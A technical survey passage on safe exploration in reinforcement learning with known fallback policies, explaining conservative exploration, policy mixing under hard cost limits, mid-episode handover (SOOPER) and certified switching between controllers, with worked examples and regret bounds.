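Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the fractional promise to decision processes. They took the sequence of policies that the learner chose as given, and compared its expected reward with the expected reward of running the fallback from the start. Comparing long-run averages instead would ignore what happens while the system settles down. Comparing realised rewards would depend too much on luck, as in bandits. An average over all the runs the learner might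 have had can't be estimated from the one run it does have.

With episodes, this becomes

Σⱼ≤ₖ V(πⱼ) ≥ (1 − ε) · k · V(q) for every k,

where πⱼ is the policy in episode j and V is its value. Every episode starts afresh, so a broken machine costs only the rest of the episode, and the problem resembles a bandit whose actions are whole policies. Before each episode, the learner takes four steps.

1. It forms the set of all models, meaning rewards and transition probabilities, that are consistent with its data.
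2. It finds the policy with the highest value under any model in the set.
3. It evaluates this policy pessimistically, using the model that gives it the lowest value, and has a similar lower bound for each exploratory policy it ran earlier.
4. It adds up these lower bounds and the fallback's known value for each fallback episode. If the total is high enough, it runs the new policy, and otherwise it runs the fallback.

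Data from fallback episodes also improve the model. With S states and A actions, the number of fallback episodes is of order

H⁵S²A ln T / (εr(εr + Δ)),

where T is the total number of steps, r is the lowest mean reward and Δ is the fallback's smallest gap to the optimal value. The denominator has the same form as for Budget-Exploration in bandits. The numerator is far larger. For three states, two actions, ten steps per episode, εr = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, the expression is 240 million before constants and the logarithm.

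Systems that run without resets are harder to handle. CUCRL2, the method for this case, uses each policy's long-run average reward and its *span*, which measures how much the total reward depends on the starting state. In the machine example with repairs, the fallback's expected total reward is 10 lower if it starts with a broken machine. CUCRL2 subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the span every time it starts an exploratory policy, in case the previous policy left the system in a bad state. It must also pass its test before it knows how long the new policy will run, so it lets each policy run at most one step longer than the one before.

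CUCRL2 has regret of order √T, but the number of fallback steps can also grow as √T instead of logarithmically. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state, so no damage can be permanent. This assumption excludes even the careful fallback in the example, because that fallback never breaks a sound machine. If the fallback did strain the machine about once in 1,000 steps, the assumption would hold, but one term in the bound on fallback steps would be about 18 trillion for a run of a million steps. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration needs the assumption.

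Their main experiment concerns a warehouse with room for six items and random demand. The fallback is a simple restocking rule that earns 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the optimal policy, so following it for all 70,000 steps would earn about 2,660 less in total. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 followed the fallback at first, then alternated, and finally behaved like the standard method. It met the performance constraint at every allowance tested, whereas the standard method often violated it during the first 15,000 steps. To estimate the budget better, they re-evaluated all past policies with new data, which the regret proof doesn't cover.

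### Evaluating policies without a model

A model of every state and action is impractical when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, keep the same test but estimate each policy's value from recorded episodes by importance weighting. Their method, COPTIMIST, multiplies the total reward of an episode by

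probability of the episode under the new policy / its average probability under the policies that ran so far.

The system's own transition probabilities appear in both parts of the ratio and cancel, leaving only the known probabilities of the actions.

These ratios multiply over the steps of an episode. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old one with probability 0.5, the weight is about 6 after 10 steps and 83 million after 100. COPTIMIST caps the weights, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the variance. It can also draw a controller's parameters once per episode, so that the weight is a single ratio instead of a product. The experiments with COPTIMIST use this version.

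Over K episodes, the regret is of order √K, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the promise similar to the one in bandits. The theorem requires another form of coverage, namely that all the policies overlap enough to keep the average squared weight finite.

On a small grid with ten-step episodes, both COPTIMIST and the earlier model-based method met the safety requirement, and the model-based method had lower regret. COPTIMIST also met the requirement in a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with 300 steps per episode and continuous states. The fallback's value was 17 and the allowance was 50%. Daoudi and colleagues limited the confidence margins to 20 in this test because wider margins needed more than 5,000 episodes. The proven guarantee doesn't hold under this limit, so the result shows that the method can work with less caution than the theory requires.

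The version for larger problems replaces importance weighting with neural networks that predict future reward, and measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ. In tests on two simulated robots, the promise held most of the time over three runs. The method needed a stricter threshold than the promise itself because the networks tended to overestimate values.

### Choosing one policy per episode under a hard limit

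An operator may want to limit a separate cost, such as energy use or wear, in every episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies this problem when an adversary can change the losses between episodes and the costs are random with fixed means. The learner starts with a fallback whose expected cost is known to be at least a *margin* d below the limit.

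Before each episode, the learner computes a pessimistic estimate of the learned policy's cost. Let e be the amount by which this estimate exceeds the limit. The learner runs the learned policy for the whole episode with probability

α = d / (d + e),

and otherwise runs the fallback. If the estimate is within the limit, α is 1. With several costs, the learner uses the smallest α that any of them requires.

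Suppose the cost limit is 2 per ten-step episode and the cost per step is at most 1. Before the learner has any data, its estimate of the learned policy's cost per episode is therefore 10, the maximum possible.

| Known cost of the fallback | Margin d | α when the estimate is 10 | α when it is 4 | α when it is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 20% | 50% |
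| 0.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 43% | 75% |

If the fallback has a cost of 1.5 and the learner's own policy has an estimated cost of 4, choosing the learner's policy with probability 0.2 and the fallback with probability 0.8 gives an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, exactly the limit. The learner draws one of the two policies at the start and follows it to the end.

The limit holds in every episode only for the expected cost before the draw. In the example, one episode in five runs a policy whose expected cost may be 4, twice the limit. Unused margin also doesn't carry over to later episodes, as it would with a reward budget. After 1,000 fallback episodes that cost 1.5 each, the limit for the next episode is still 2.

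The learner runs the fallback e/d times on average for each run of the learned policy. At the start of the example, this ratio is 80 for a margin of 0.1 and about 5 for a margin of 1.5. Zuo and Stradi use the ratio to show that the regret of the basic method, S-OPS, is of order √T/d over T episodes. The excess e comes mainly from estimation error, which shrinks as the learner runs the learned policy. The sum of αe over all episodes is therefore of order √T, and dividing it by d bounds the number of fallback episodes. An earlier analysis by Stradi and colleagues replaced α with its smallest possible value and obtained √T/d² for margins below 1.

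Another policy may have a much larger margin than the fallback. Zuo and Stradi's new method, MA-OPS, first looks for one, using the same mixing rule to stay within the limit. It keeps an optimistic estimate of ρ, the largest margin any policy could have, and a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's margin. When the pessimistic estimate reaches half the optimistic one, the candidate becomes the new fallback, with a margin of at least ρ/2. The regret is then of order

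√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. With T = 1,000,000, d = 0.1 and ρ = 1, this is 1,010, compared with 10,000 for S-OPS.

No safe algorithm can improve on this order. For the second term, the proof uses two low-loss actions, one with a low cost and one with a high cost. Until the learner knows which is which, it can give them a total probability of only about d/ρ. Each trial of one of these actions provides information of order ρ², so the learner needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell them apart, and it mostly plays the higher-loss fallback during those episodes.

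The omitted factors are large. For ten-step episodes, 50 states and 4 actions, the bound on the search in the same example is on the order of 10 million episodes.

Without a known safe policy, guarantees for the learning period are weaker. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies the case where a safe policy exists but the learner doesn't know it. Its algorithm limits the total violation over K episodes to order √K, but in this total, episodes well within the constraint can offset episodes that break it.

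### Handing over within an episode

A learner that commits to a policy for a whole episode can't react when the episode starts to go wrong. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the fallback take over partway through. Their method, SOOPER, limits the expected total cost of each episode, with later costs discounted. Before each action it adds up

- the cost so far in the episode, and
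- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes this action and follows the fallback from then on.

If the sum is below the limit, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback controls the rest of the episode. Since every action must leave the fallback able to finish within the limit, the learner always has a safe way to continue.

In the machine example, suppose each broken step has a cost of 1, the limit is 5, and there is no discounting. Running fast leads to a breakdown of about 20 steps, so the learner rejects it before straining the machine. If the fallback instead prevents a strained machine from breaking down nine times out of ten, the predicted cost of running fast is about 2. That is acceptable at the start of an episode, but not once the episode has accumulated a cost of 4.

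The proof requires the fallback policy, once it takes over, to keep control until the end of the episode. The pseudocode repeats the test at every step and could return control to the learned policy, so a programmer has to add this condition.

SOOPER learns a model of how the system moves and trains the learned policy mostly in simulation. A simulated episode stops when the fallback would take over, and the learned policy then receives the reward the fallback is expected to earn from there. The learned policy therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages exploration, which reduces that uncertainty and so permits more actions.

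The safety theorem assumes that the fallback meets the limit under every model that is plausible at the start. It also restricts the fallback's future cost in every state, including states the fallback wouldn't normally visit. The system must be smooth, with known limits on how sharply it can respond, and the model's error bars must be valid. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and all other constants set to 1, the penalty is about 2,970 times the uncertainty.

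The regret bound over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the system. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For 10,000 episodes, N^(1/7) is only 3.7, so the bound isn't useful for runs of ordinary length.

### Experiments with policy priors

The experiments are stronger evidence for SOOPER than its regret bound. Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks in simulators with the wrong dynamics, then continued learning with the correct dynamics. Across five simulated tasks, with five runs each, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. In each task, its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Costs were averaged, usually over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

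SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it controlled a pole from three stacked 64 × 64-pixel images, and when its fallback came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The fallback came from a physics-based simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout.

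Wendl and colleagues also tested the separate parts of the method. When they reduced the goal size in a navigation task from 0.3 to 0.15, learners that started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the old policy and used simple braking as its fallback was safe but slower than SOOPER. In two other tasks, a version that didn't stop simulated episodes at the handover kept incurring high costs, because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the fallback.

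SOOPER also stayed safe when random disturbances changed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fallbacks were trained without these disturbances but were cautious enough to handle them. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, and nobody has proved that this gives valid error bars.

### Certified switching between controllers

Control engineers often use a linear model, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus another matrix times the input, plus noise. The cost is a quadratic function of state and input, and the controller sets the input to a matrix K, called the *gain*, times the state. A *stabilising* gain keeps the state from growing without limit. It is a natural fallback because engineers can often find one that is safe, though inefficient.

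Some systems have several modes, such as a patient's responses to different drugs. Switching between modes can be dangerous even if every mode is stable. Suppose mode 1 turns the state (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), and mode 2 turns it into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). In either mode alone, the state shrinks toward zero. If the system alternates at every step, the state grows by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. The controller therefore needs a fallback gain for each mode and also has to stay in each mode long enough for the state to shrink.

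*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) studies a system whose modes have unknown dynamics. Someone other than the algorithm chooses the order of the modes, as a doctor might choose the next drug, and reveals only the next mode. The algorithm decides when to switch and which gain to use. Safety means that the expected squared size of the state at each switch is at most a fraction *a* of its value at the previous switch, plus an allowance for noise.

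The required time in a mode comes from an energy function of the state that shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − η per step, apart from noise. Converting between energy and the size of the state can lose a factor of ρ in the current mode and χ in the next. The controller must therefore wait at least

ln(ρχ/a) / ln(1/(1 − η))

steps. With ρ = χ = 4, a = 0.5 and η = 0.2, it waits 16 steps.

On entering a mode, the algorithm uses the learned gain only if it has spent enough time there before. With the exponent that gives the best regret bound, the condition for a mode with n past steps is

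n + c ≥ ( ln(2mt/δ) )⁴,

where m is the number of state variables, t is the current step, δ is a failure probability and c is a constant. Otherwise, it uses the fallback gain. With m = 4, t = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 177,000. It grows so slowly with t that the number of fallback periods is only of order (ln(s/δ))⁴ per mode over s switches. The algorithm adds random noise to the input under either gain so that it keeps learning.

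This certificate depends on how long the algorithm has collected data, not on how well the learned gain has performed. It is valid only if the initial estimate is already close to the true system and the operator knows limits on the system's size and optimal cost. The published constants also need correction. The formula for c contains a second constant that depends on c, and combining the two formulas gives a quadratic with no real solution unless the system's matrices are close to zero.

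For M modes and s switches, the regret is of order M^(1/4)·s^(3/4) plus the number of *malignant* switches, up to logarithmic factors. A switch is malignant if the optimal future cost is higher in the new mode than in the old one from at least one state. If the system alternates between a low-cost mode and a high-cost one, half the switches are malignant, so the bound grows linearly in s.

For a system with a single mode, *Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (2023) uses the observed state to decide when to fall back. If the state grows too large, a "circuit breaker" applies the known stabilising gain for a minimum time before the learned controller can return. The breaker trips only finitely many times, and the regret is of order √T with probability one. This method can detect a bad learned controller that a rule based on the number of past steps would allow, but only after the state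 has started to grow.

### What each method must know about the fallback

| Method | What the operator must know | What fails if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative exploration | The fallback's value or, without resets, its long-run average and span | The learner miscalculates the budget and may break its promise without noticing |
| Mixing by episode | An upper bound on the fallback's expected cost that is below the limit | The mixture exceeds the limit |
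| Handing over within an episode | That the fallback meets the limit under every plausible model | The fallback takes over but still exceeds the limit |
| Certified switching | A stabilising gain for each mode and a good initial estimate of the system | The state keeps growing while the controller waits |

A learner can explore conservatively without knowing the fallback's value in advance if it estimates that value from data. Daoudi and colleagues use a high estimate for the required reward and a low estimate for the reward earned in fallback episodes. This is safe, but it counts the same uncertainty twice, as in the bandit case.

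Episode-level mixing can exceed the cost limit if the bound on the fallback's cost is too low. In the example with a limit of 2, suppose the operator believes that the fallback costs 1.5, but it really costs 1.8. If the learned policy costs 4 and runs in 20% of episodes, the average cost is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.24, which is over the limit even though the learned policy costs no more than the learner estimated. A bound that is too high is safe, but it reduces the margin and slows learning.

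The waiting rule's formula relies on the state shrinking in every step. If the gain doesn't stabilise the system, the rule does harm, because each extra step in the mode makes the state larger.

A long operating record can confirm a fallback's average reward and cost in the states it usually visits, but it contains little evidence about whether the fallback can recover from states that only a learned policy would reach. Before relying on a handover, an operator therefore needs to start the fallback from such states, in a simulator or under supervision, and check that it recovers.
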